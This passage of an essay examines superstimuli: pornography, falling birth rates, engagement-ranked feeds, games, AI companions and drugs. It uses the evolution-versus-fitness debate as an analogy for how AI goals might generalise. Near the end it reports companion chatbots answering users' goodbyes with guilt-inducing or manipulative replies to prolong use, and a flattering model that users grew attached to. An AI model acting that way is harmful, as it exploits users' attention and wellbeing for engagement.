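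In *Gender Differences in Associations Between Problematic Pornography Use and Symptoms of Depression*, De Luca, Ciocca and colleagues (2026) analysed the same survey and found a correlation of 0.25 between PPCS scores and symptoms of depression, with the strongest link among men. Unhappy people may turn to pornography for comfort, pornography may make some people unhappy, or something else may cause both. Because the survey questioned each person only once, its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

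Abstaining from pornography seems fairly easy for most regular users. In a 2023 experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, 176 students who watched it at least three times a week either tried to stop for seven days or carried on as usual. The two groups showed no overall difference in withdrawal symptoms, although there were signs of stronger cravings among people who watched daily and already had a problem.

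### Moral disapproval

Some people who call themselves addicted to pornography watch very little of it. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* describe patients who seek treatment for normal or even low levels of sexual behaviour because it violates their beliefs. Psychologists call this moral incongruence. *From Pornography to Somatic Symptoms* sets out a model in which people can suffer because they can't control their use or because they think it is wrong.

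Moral disapproval can inflate self-reports of problematic pornography use. A man who watches once a week and thinks it is a sin may repeatedly try to stop and fail, and so report loss of control, while a man who watches just as often but sees nothing wrong with it has no reason to try. The short screen focuses on control and craving, which may be why its scores correlated more strongly with moral disapproval in the International Sex Survey (0.26) than the long scale's did (0.08). People who disapproved more strongly also watched slightly less on average, but were slightly more likely to say they were addicted.

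These correlations are modest, and scores on the long scale correlated much more strongly with how often people watched (0.68). Moral disapproval can't explain away most heavy use. The official criteria for compulsive sexual behaviour disorder exclude distress that comes only from moral disapproval, which makes sense for a doctor deciding whom to treat. But that distress is relevant to what people want on reflection. Someone who watches pornography and believes it is wrong is following a desire they do not endorse, even if they watch only once a month.

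### Pornography and partnered sex

If pornography were a strong substitute for sex, people with unlimited access to it would have less sex, and in Britain they do. Adults under 45 now report having sex about twice a month, down from three times in 2010 and four times in 1990, according to *Major shifts in sex lives of people in Britain* (2026), a summary by LSHTM, one of the institutions that run Natsal. Much of the fall comes from young people who have never had sex, now about a third of those aged 16 to 24.

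The details don't fit well with the idea that pornography is simply replacing sex. The share of young people who had never had sex stayed at around one in five from 1990 to 2010, while online pornography went from almost nothing to a mass medium. Smartphones later made it easier to watch in private, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect. But CBS News' *Brits are having less sex, but watching a lot of porn* (2026) reports that the share who had never had sex later rose from 18% to 38% among young women and from 18% to 28% among young men. Young men watch far more pornography. If pornography were making them lose interest in partners, some young women would go without partners too, but it is hard to see why the women's share would rise by twice as much.

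Natsal's researchers decline to name a single cause. Wendy Macdowall, one of them, told Willmoth that the fall coincided with more mental illness, less drinking, more time online and more young adults living with their parents. South and Lei found some of the same patterns in American data in 2021. A decline in casual sex among young adults went along with less drinking and, among men, with more computer gaming and more of them living with their parents.

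Natsal also surveys different people in each round, so it can show that a population changed but not whether the people who started watching pornography were the ones who stopped having sex. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they can at least show which came first. Brown and L'Engle (2009) followed 967 American adolescents for two years from about age 14. Those who had already seen pornography at the start were more likely to have had intercourse by the end, the opposite of what we would expect if pornography replaced sex. Perry and Schleifer (2018) followed married Americans and found that 11% of those who began watching pornography between two survey rounds had divorced by the next round, compared with 6% of those who had not begun.

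Knowing whether pornography use or a change in sexual activity came first doesn't establish that one caused the other. A teenager with a strong sex drive may look for pornography first, because it is easier to find, and a partner later. Someone in a failing marriage may start watching because the sex has already stopped. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, but to rule out the effects of the others they would have to assign pornography at random for years, which nobody is likely to do. *Pornography use, demographic and sexual health characteristics among university students*, which surveyed 450 Iranian students, has the same problem. Users reported more sexual desire and more extramarital relationships than non-users, but were less satisfied with how often they had sex. Pornography probably replaces sex for some people and accompanies it for others, and the evidence that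 it caused the national decline is weak.

### Sex without conception

Contraception is a clearer case of people pursuing sex without its original function, because its purpose is to prevent conception. The World Health Organization estimated that 874 million women used modern methods in 2021. In Britain, the Natsal survey found that 81% of women at risk of an unintended pregnancy used an effective method. Most users want to have sex while choosing when to have children and how many, rather than to give up parenthood permanently.

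Contraception also removed a major deterrent to sex, the risk of pregnancy. A person who wanted to maximise sexual pleasure would have responded by having far more sex than the British figure of twice a month. But in the 2010–12 round of Natsal, half of women and almost two-thirds of men said they would prefer to have sex more often. They lacked time, energy or a willing partner, so the low figure doesn't mean that people have all the sex they want.

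Pornography has few of those limits, so it is a better test of whether the desire is a *satiable preference*, one that a finite amount can fully satisfy. Use of a quarter of an hour a month suggests that the desire is satiable for most people. But people may instead stop early because pornography gives them only part of what they want from sex, which includes affection and being wanted by someone. A product that also seemed to return affection, as AI companions do, would be a harder test.

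### The empty queue at the sperm bank

Biologists measure how well a person passes on genes by *inclusive fitness*, which counts the person's own children plus the extra children they help relatives have, weighted by relatedness. A child shares half of a parent's genes and a niece about a quarter, so helping a sister have two more children counts as much as having one child.

British rules let a single sperm donor help create up to ten families. If each had two children, he would have 20, ten times as many as a father of two, in return for some visits to a clinic and without the cost of raising them. A man who wanted to maximise his descendants would pay to donate, but few men apply even though clinics pay donors.

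Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people are not trying to maximise genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He asks whether you would agree to die and be replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. A fitness maximiser would consider this about the best offer imaginable, but most people find it horrible. He also thinks parents would still love their children if the children somehow swapped their genes for silicon, because parents love the children themselves.

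The sperm bank is the most practical version of his point, and commenters on So8res's post debated it. Martin Randall, who had looked into donating, reported that banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, that customers then pass over many of those accepted, and that donors must abstain from orgasm between regular donations. Donating therefore takes more effort and is less likely to produce children than it seems, though a maximiser would still try. Ben Pace extended the argument to women, who are born with far more eggs than they can ever use. He suggested that many women could have 50 to 100 children through egg donation and paid surrogates, and that in a world of maximisers rich women would pay poorer ones to bear thousands for them. Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that society would condemn any woman who tried this and might shun her children.

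A few men do behave somewhat like maximisers. In 2023 a Dutch court banned Jonathan Meijer from donating any more sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements. His case shows that a man can father hundreds of children with existing technology, and that other people may object.

Quintin Pope argues that people never wanted genetic fitness itself, because their ancestors had no concept of it. Evolution could only reward things those ancestors were able to notice, such as sex, status and the company of their children. Pope adds that an AI will know what human values are while it is still in training, which is one reason he doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI.

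### Falling birth rates

Many people want children, even if they don't want as many descendants as possible. Tekofsky says she knows people who make every major decision in life around the number and quality of their offspring. Another commenter, tailcalled, replied that such people are a small minority, and that parents in rich countries invest far more in each child than fitness requires. Children there almost always survive, so someone maximising fitness would spend less on each child and have more of them. Rob Bensinger similarly proposed asking whether these parents would have many poor children with few prospects if that produced the most grandchildren, or whether the idea would repel them.

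The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The United Nations put the world's rate at about 2.2 in 2024, down from around 5 in the 1960s. That year the rate was 1.41 in England and Wales and 0.75 in South Korea. At South Korea's rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before. Sub-Saharan Africa was still above 4, however, and the world's population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion. One commenter on Soares's post saw this growth as a sign that humans have served their genes rather well by accident. Randall objected that selection doesn't act on the species as a whole, so a large population doesn't show that anyone in it is pursuing fitness.

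Researchers disagree about why births have fallen. Contraception gave couples a way to limit births, but it can't be the whole cause, since French couples were already having fewer children in the late eighteenth century. The usual economic account is that more children survived, schooling made each one more expensive, and women with good wages gave up more by staying at home. That explains the long decline better than the recent one. Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2022) looked for an economic or policy change that could account for the fall in American births after 2007 and found none that explained much of it. They suggested that young adults' priorities had shifted.

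Surveys support both views. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries for the United Nations Population Fund, 39% of people said that money had limited, or would limit, how many children they had. But in Britain the share of women who say they don't want children rose from 8% to 17% in about a decade, according to Willmoth. If the main obstacle is money, people still want children as much as before, and cheaper housing might raise the birth rate. If priorities have changed, a desire that still tracked reproduction fairly well is weakening relative to other desires.

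### Selection for wanting children

Tekofsky thinks this situation is temporary. When sex reliably led to babies, selection favoured people who wanted sex. Now that contraception is common, selection favours people who want children. She expects that after enough generations, most people will descend from them.

Inherited differences in family size can raise the birth rate quickly. Suppose that a tenth of women have three children each, the rest have one, and every daughter has as many children as her mother did. The number of women with three children then triples relative to the rest in each generation. Their share rises from 10% to 25%, 50% and then 75% over three generations, or about ninety years, and the average number of children per woman rises from 1.2 to 2.5.

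Real daughters copy their mothers much less faithfully. In rich countries the correlation between parents' number of children and their children's is usually only about 0.1 to 0.2, and customs can change several times before genes change much. Selection could also favour something other than a wish for children, such as carelessness with contraception or membership of a religion that encourages large families. Even if Tekofsky is right about the future, people today still have the desires that evolved before the pill. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, pointed out that a powerful AI might not go through a second round of selection that would correct it.

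Soares and his critics can both use this history. People invented reliable ways to satisfy sexual desire without reproducing, and hardly anyone felt they were betraying their genes. Soares imagines an AI that invents the equivalent of a condom for human goodness, which would give it whatever it came to enjoy about behaving well without the part that people valued. His critics can reply that the same inventions gave people nearly unlimited access to arousal, and that most used only a little of it and still fell in love and raised children.

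Which of these matters more depends on which goal evolution was supposed to instil. If the goal was to spread genes, people dropped it as soon as they could. If it was to love one's children, most parents still love theirs and would refuse a pill that stopped them.

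## Media and games tuned for engagement

Pornography appeals mainly to one desire, while social media feeds and video games appeal to several. People are curious about one another, want approval, pay attention to threats and enjoy getting better at things. Each of these traits helped hunter-gatherers. Someone who noticed that two neighbours had quarrelled could avoid taking the wrong side, and a child who liked throwing stones at a target grew up to be a better hunter. Feeds now supply quarrels between strangers and approval from people the user will never meet, and games supply steady progress at skills that often have no use outside the game.

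Searching for the most attractive version is also much faster for media and games than for food. Dr Pepper's new flavour took 3,904 tastings to develop, while a large social network records more reactions than that every minute.

### How a feed is ranked

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter users create about 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred. The platform earns money from advertisements, so it benefits when people stay. It can't tell in advance how much someone will enjoy a post, so it relies on *engagement*, meaning things it can count, such as likes, comments and minutes watched.

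For each post it might show, the system predicts the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Facebook puts the post with the highest score at the top of the feed. In 2018 it introduced a set of weights for what it called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of *The Wall Street Journal* found the main weights in internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the poster and the person responding were.

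Suppose that one friend posts a photo of her new baby and another posts an insult aimed at a politician's supporters. The next day, most people who saw both are glad they saw the photo and wish they had missed the insult. The probabilities here are invented:

| Reaction | Weight | Baby photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5% | 12% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 4% |
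| Substantial comment | 30 | 2% | 6% |
| **Score** | | **1.20** | **2.65** |

The insult easily outscores the photo, but this result depends on the decision to count one long comment as thirty likes. If every reaction had counted equally, the photo would have won by 0.38 to 0.27. The formula also gives a long comment 30 points whether it is congratulatory or furious.

Facebook had reasons for its weights that sounded good at the time. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, its head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), promised more posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". KEYT reported that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used the answers to adjust the weights. Facebook also had a commercial motive. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal charts from late 2017 showing that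 people were liking, commenting and resharing less than before.

Goodhart's law applied here, since comments had been a fair sign of a worthwhile conversation until publishers had a reason to provoke them. In autumn 2018 the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed told Facebook that one of BuzzFeed's most divisive posts, a list of things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. In Poland, one political party's staff estimated that the new ranking had shifted their posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

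Facebook's own researchers proposed fixes, and Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg resisted some of them because he worried that people would engage less. At least one fix did not reduce engagement. Facebook's feed ranking had at first counted an angry-face reaction five times as much as a like. In 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook had cut that weight to zero the year before, and that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active.

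### Why more engagement can leave users worse off

A company that cared only about its users' happiness could make a similar mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

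Their model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered self, whose welfare is the one that counts. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item, such as a video, while the considered self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of doing something else with the same time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
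- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.

The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave but keeps scrolling for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. This lasts for p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each one wastes W. The user's expected welfare S and the expected length of the session T are therefore:

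S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

For example, let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average, and the platform can make its content harder to put down by raising p:

| p | Items viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

If p rises any further, a visit does the user more harm than good, and the user quits. The platform can see how many items people view but not how much good the viewing does them. If it maximises viewing, it will raise p to the value in the last row, where users get no net benefit from their visits. Better content would also lengthen sessions, by raising q, so the platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether p or q has risen.

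Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that is both more enjoyable and harder to put down. Here, user welfare first rises with engagement and then falls, but it is still zero when engagement reaches its maximum.

The zero depends on the optimistic assumption that people know how long they will scroll and stay away when a visit isn't worth it. People who underestimate their future scrolling would keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off. But platforms also test whether users return over weeks or months, which gives them a reason to stop short of driving people away. Food companies had an easier task because Moskowitz could ask his tasters how much they liked each drink, and he might have chosen a different recipe if he had only counted sips.

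### What users say they want

Researchers have to ask people whether they want what a ranked feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the top ten posts from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also took the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

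The ranked posts expressed moderately more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Participants said they wanted posts like the ranked ones only very slightly more than posts like the unranked ones (by 0.06), and for political posts they preferred the unranked ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed, so ranking increased use without giving people much more of what they said they wanted.

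When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted to see, the anger fell. But much of the hostility that disappeared was aimed at the reader's own side, and posts from the other side became rarer. Stated preferences are therefore a flawed proxy too. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they judged posts one at a time in a survey, which differs from scrolling past them.

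People can state a preference in a survey without acting on it, so *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) examined what people would do to restrain themselves. The researchers ran their experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 Americans who had Android phones. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers over about three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, which suggests that the use was partly habit.

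Other participants were not paid to cut down but were given a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. They reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Someone who always did what they had planned would not need a limit. From the two results together, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the assumptions of an economic model, whereas the 16% was measured directly. The estimated share is large, but it implies that people would still choose more than two-thirds of their current use if they had no self-control problems.

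People may also use a platform they would rather nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked what it would be worth to have the other students at their university leave too, and some of the answers had real consequences. In an early version of the paper, the average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave alone but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports that a later version put the share of users who were worse off because the platform existed at 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram.

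This finding is evidence against the platforms, but not especially strong evidence that they are superstimuli. A student who stays on Instagram because all her friends arrange their evenings there may find the feed dull. A company can profit from the fear of being left out without making anything irresistible. Individual willpower doesn't solve this problem, because each student loses by leaving alone.

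People spend a lot of time on social media, but the amount has stopped growing. GWI, a market research company, analysed the habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries for the *Financial Times* in 2025. These adults spent 2 hours and 20 minutes a day on social media at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022, though use in North America was still rising. Teenagers spend more time on it, and those in the United States averaged 4.8 hours a day in a 2023 Gallup survey. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 45% of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022, and 44% said they had cut back.

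### Games since 2007

In March 2007, a little over two years after *World of Warcraft* came out, Yudkowsky predicted that the market would keep supplying the most engaging video games it could. He noted that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest.

Part of the forecast has come true. In 2007 most companies sold a game once or charged a monthly fee, so they earned no more when someone played longer in an evening. Many now give the game away and sell extras inside it, which gives them a reason to keep people playing. They use daily login rewards and limited-time events to do this. Figures published by Roblox, a platform popular with children, work out to 2.8 hours a day per daily user in the third quarter of 2025, up from 2.5 a year earlier.

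For most people, though, gaming remains a modest hobby. Aguiar and colleagues found in American time diaries that men aged 21 to 30 played for about two hours a week in the mid-2000s and between three and four hours a decade later. This is a big proportional increase in a group that plays a lot, but the later figure is still only about half an hour a day. Newzoo, which sells data to the industry, found that average playing time on computers and consoles fell by 26% between early 2021, when the pandemic kept people at home, and the end of 2023.

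The World Health Organization now recognises *gaming disorder*, in which a person loses control over gaming, puts it ahead of other parts of life and continues despite the harm, normally for at least a year. Stevens and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated that about 3% of people have it, or 2% counting only the studies with better samples. Przybylski and colleagues (2017) had put the figure at no more than 1%. As with pornography, estimates depend on the questionnaire. Researchers have changed questionnaires so often that nobody knows whether the rate has risen since 2007.

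Competition between games may have raised total playing time less than Yudkowsky expected because people have limited free time. A game that is 5% more engaging than its rival can take the rival's players without anyone playing longer. Games also compete for that time with feeds, which are easier to start and have no controls to learn. His forecast probably fits TikTok better than it fits the games he had in mind.

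### Feeds and companions made by AI

Until recently, a feed could only choose from what people had posted. Kleinberg and colleagues thought that even this gave platforms extraordinary control, and compared them to a host who could bioengineer potato chips to make guests eat as many as possible. A platform that generates its own videos is even more like that host, because it could make a thousand variants for one viewer and keep whichever held their attention longest.

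AI-generated videos are already common on ordinary feeds. In 2025 the software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and found that 21% of the first 500 short videos in its feed were AI-generated. Feeds made up entirely of such videos have done less well. OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads in under five days after its launch in September 2025, but downloads fell sharply over the winter, and in March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app. Sora let people make videos of themselves and their friends and did not tune each video to its viewer, so its failure is weak evidence about how a feed of individually tuned videos would fare.

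AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, have been more successful. They offer the apparent affection that pornography lacks, at any hour, and need nothing in return. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a charity that campaigns on children and technology, 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, though 80% spent more time with their friends than with the AI. Serious use seems rarer. In a Pew survey published in February 2026, 12% of teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

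Some companion apps are plainly designed to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular apps. The chatbot responded to roughly two in five with something manipulative, such as a guilt-inducing remark or a hint that it had more to tell them. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies drew up to 14 times as much further conversation as a plain goodbye. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. This further conversation corresponds to the extra items in Kleinberg's model, which the user views after deciding to leave.

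Whether AI companions harm people over months is less clear. De Freitas had earlier found that a session with one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025, the heaviest ChatGPT users among 981 participants ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

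Strong attachment affects a small share of users, but that can still be many people. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattering users, from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested as if they were losing a friend.

### Courts and regulators

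Courts have begun to treat engagement as a design fault. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts at $6 million. The verdict covers one person's case, so it can't establish how often such services cause harm.

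A much larger case ended in a proposed settlement in August 2026, during the second week of its trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which still needed court approval. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. These users could also choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm.

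If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, Meta's would become stricter, with the daily limit falling to one hour and the nightly block running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would also pay $5 billion on top of the original $12.1 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. These conditions make sense if a company most fears losing teenagers to a competitor without limits. They support Yudkowsky's claim that competition pushes products further than any single seller would need to go, and they suggest restraining all the sellers at once as a remedy.

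The European Commission has challenged the design of feeds under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In February, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which it said put users into "autopilot mode", and found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. In July, the Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) quotes the July announcement's demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender and questions the announcement's legality.

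The newest finding, from November, concerns how TikTok often follows one video with many similar ones. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), this can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate". All three of the Commission's findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them.

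### Who optimised

Companies chose a metric, and algorithms selected whatever raised it. Users contributed by reacting to what they saw, but they did not search for the most compelling feed themselves, and many objected to the result. They set limits on their own phones, told researchers they disliked the political posts they were getting, and would have paid for TikTok to disappear from their campus. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent with imperfect desires will push those desires to extremes on its own initiative.

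The companies are better evidence for that view. The people who ran Facebook had ordinary human values, and some of its staff saw the harm and proposed fixes, yet the company kept pursuing its metric for years. Much of the restraint came from outside, when users left or governments intervened. But even though the companies can learn from billions of people's reactions, the average adult spends only a little over two hours a day on social media, and that figure has been falling.

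## Drugs, gambling and direct brain stimulation

Drugs and electrodes can stimulate the brain's reward system without most of the behaviour that other superstimuli require, such as drinking something sweet or posting online for approval. The reward system's original function was to make animals repeat useful behaviour, such as eating ripe fruit. *Wireheading* is stimulating one's own reward system directly instead of getting what normally triggers it. The word comes from science fiction, and the idea comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s.

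### Rats with electrodes

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), and other laboratories soon built on it.

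*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the usual experiment. A rat stood in a small box with a pedal that sent a current into its brain for up to half a second per press. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in their way, and then five times an hour or less. With the current on, the rate depended on where the electrode was. Some rats with electrodes near the front of the brain pressed about 200 times an hour. Rates of around 5,000 an hour were common when the electrode was in the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and thirst.

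Some rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal for brain stimulation. They put up with far more pain than rats that had gone a day without food did for a meal. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press for food or for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation and starved.

A rat could get enough even of direct brain stimulation, but this also depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with its electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

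Most of these rats had nothing else to do. The experiments measure how hard an animal will work for stimulation, but they can't show whether it would choose stimulation over a good alternative, or whether it enjoys the stimulation.

### People with electrodes

Surgeons have put electrodes into the brains of well over 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, but very few reports describe anyone using them compulsively. The most famous patient is B-19, a depressed 24-year-old. The psychiatrist Robert Heath treated him in New Orleans around 1970 and tried to "cure" him of homosexuality. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button for his electrodes about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended.

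*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986; quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008) describes a 48-year-old woman who found that an electrode meant to relieve her chronic pain also caused erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing properly. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

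Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), doubt that the two patients found a pleasure too strong to resist. They separate *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the pull towards it. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, but he never quoted B-19 saying so. The current made B-19 want sex and more current, but satisfied neither desire. Portenoy's patient felt anxious and extremely thirsty during stimulation. Heath had already concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), from two earlier patients, that people will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

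Animal experiments support the distinction. BBC's *The science of addiction* describes how Berridge removed dopamine, a chemical messenger central to the reward system, from rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking sugar but still licked their lips when he fed it to them. When he activated a rat's dopamine system near a metal stick that gave mild shocks, the rat kept going back to touch the stick.

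If Berridge and Kringelbach are right, wanting is itself a proxy. It normally leads an animal to things that it likes and that are good for it, but an electrode can cause wanting without providing either. The electrodes may not have given the patients bliss, which weakens both sides' use of the human cases. Neither the patients' compulsion nor other people's lack of interest in electrodes shows whether people would give up everything for bliss or turn it down. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that a future electrode might produce bliss.

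### Rats with a choice

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between two levers. One delivered cocaine straight into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. Nearly all the rats (94%) preferred saccharin.

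The researchers tried to reverse this result by raising the dose of cocaine sixfold, making the rats wait up to 18 seconds for the saccharin, and raising the number of presses needed for either reward to eight. The rats still preferred saccharin. Another 11 rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for about three weeks and more than tripled their intake, a typical sign of addiction. After ten days of choosing between the two rewards, none of them preferred cocaine.

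Lenoir and colleagues pooled earlier measurements and confirmed that cocaine raises dopamine in the reward system far more than sweet water does. A rat that maximised this dopamine signal would have chosen cocaine, so the rats that chose sweet water were pursuing something else, even though dopamine strongly influences what rats pursue.

Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the rats chose saccharin over cocaine because saccharin is a superstimulus for sweet receptors that evolved when sugar was scarce. Saccharin is artificial and, like cocaine, has no nutritional value, so the experiment is evidence that rats can resist cocaine but not that they prefer natural rewards. The result may not hold for primates. In earlier studies, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even while they lost a lot of weight.

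A minority of rats did behave like addicts. The same laboratory's *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) reports that fewer than 15% of the rats with the heaviest past use kept taking cocaine when they were hungry and could have had sugar instead.

Marco Venniro's experiments let rats choose between a drug and a natural reward, the company of another rat. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from NIDA, the American drug research institute where he did the work, reports that the rats chose company over either drug. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that they did so whatever the dose, however long they had gone without the drug, and even if they scored high on a test of addiction. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 study in which rats also chose company over cocaine, unless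 the company came after a long delay or with a punishment.

These exceptions matter for people. Venniro's rats could get a companion immediately by pressing a lever, but a lonely person may need months to make a friend and can buy a drug the same evening. The result also may not hold for every drug. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports the opposite preference for alcohol.

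Social contact and drugs also act on some of the same brain circuits. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified the cells that became active when rats met young companions. Rats would then work to have those cells stimulated directly, much as Olds's rats had worked for electrical current. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would give up a real companion for this stimulation.

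### How many users become dependent

The best-known estimates for people come from Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), who analysed a large American survey. They estimated how likely a user of each drug was to become dependent, and Drug Policy Facts reproduces their main figures:

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
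| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Cocaine acts fast, and half of the people who became dependent on it did so within about four years after first using it, compared with 27 years for nicotine.

The lifetime figure for nicotine leaves out everyone who tried a few cigarettes and stopped, because the survey counted people as smokers only if they had smoked at least 100. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* describes an older survey in which 32% of tobacco users and 15% of drinkers had become dependent. But tobacco is still highly addictive. Birge and colleagues pooled surveys in 2018 and estimated that 69% of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a while.

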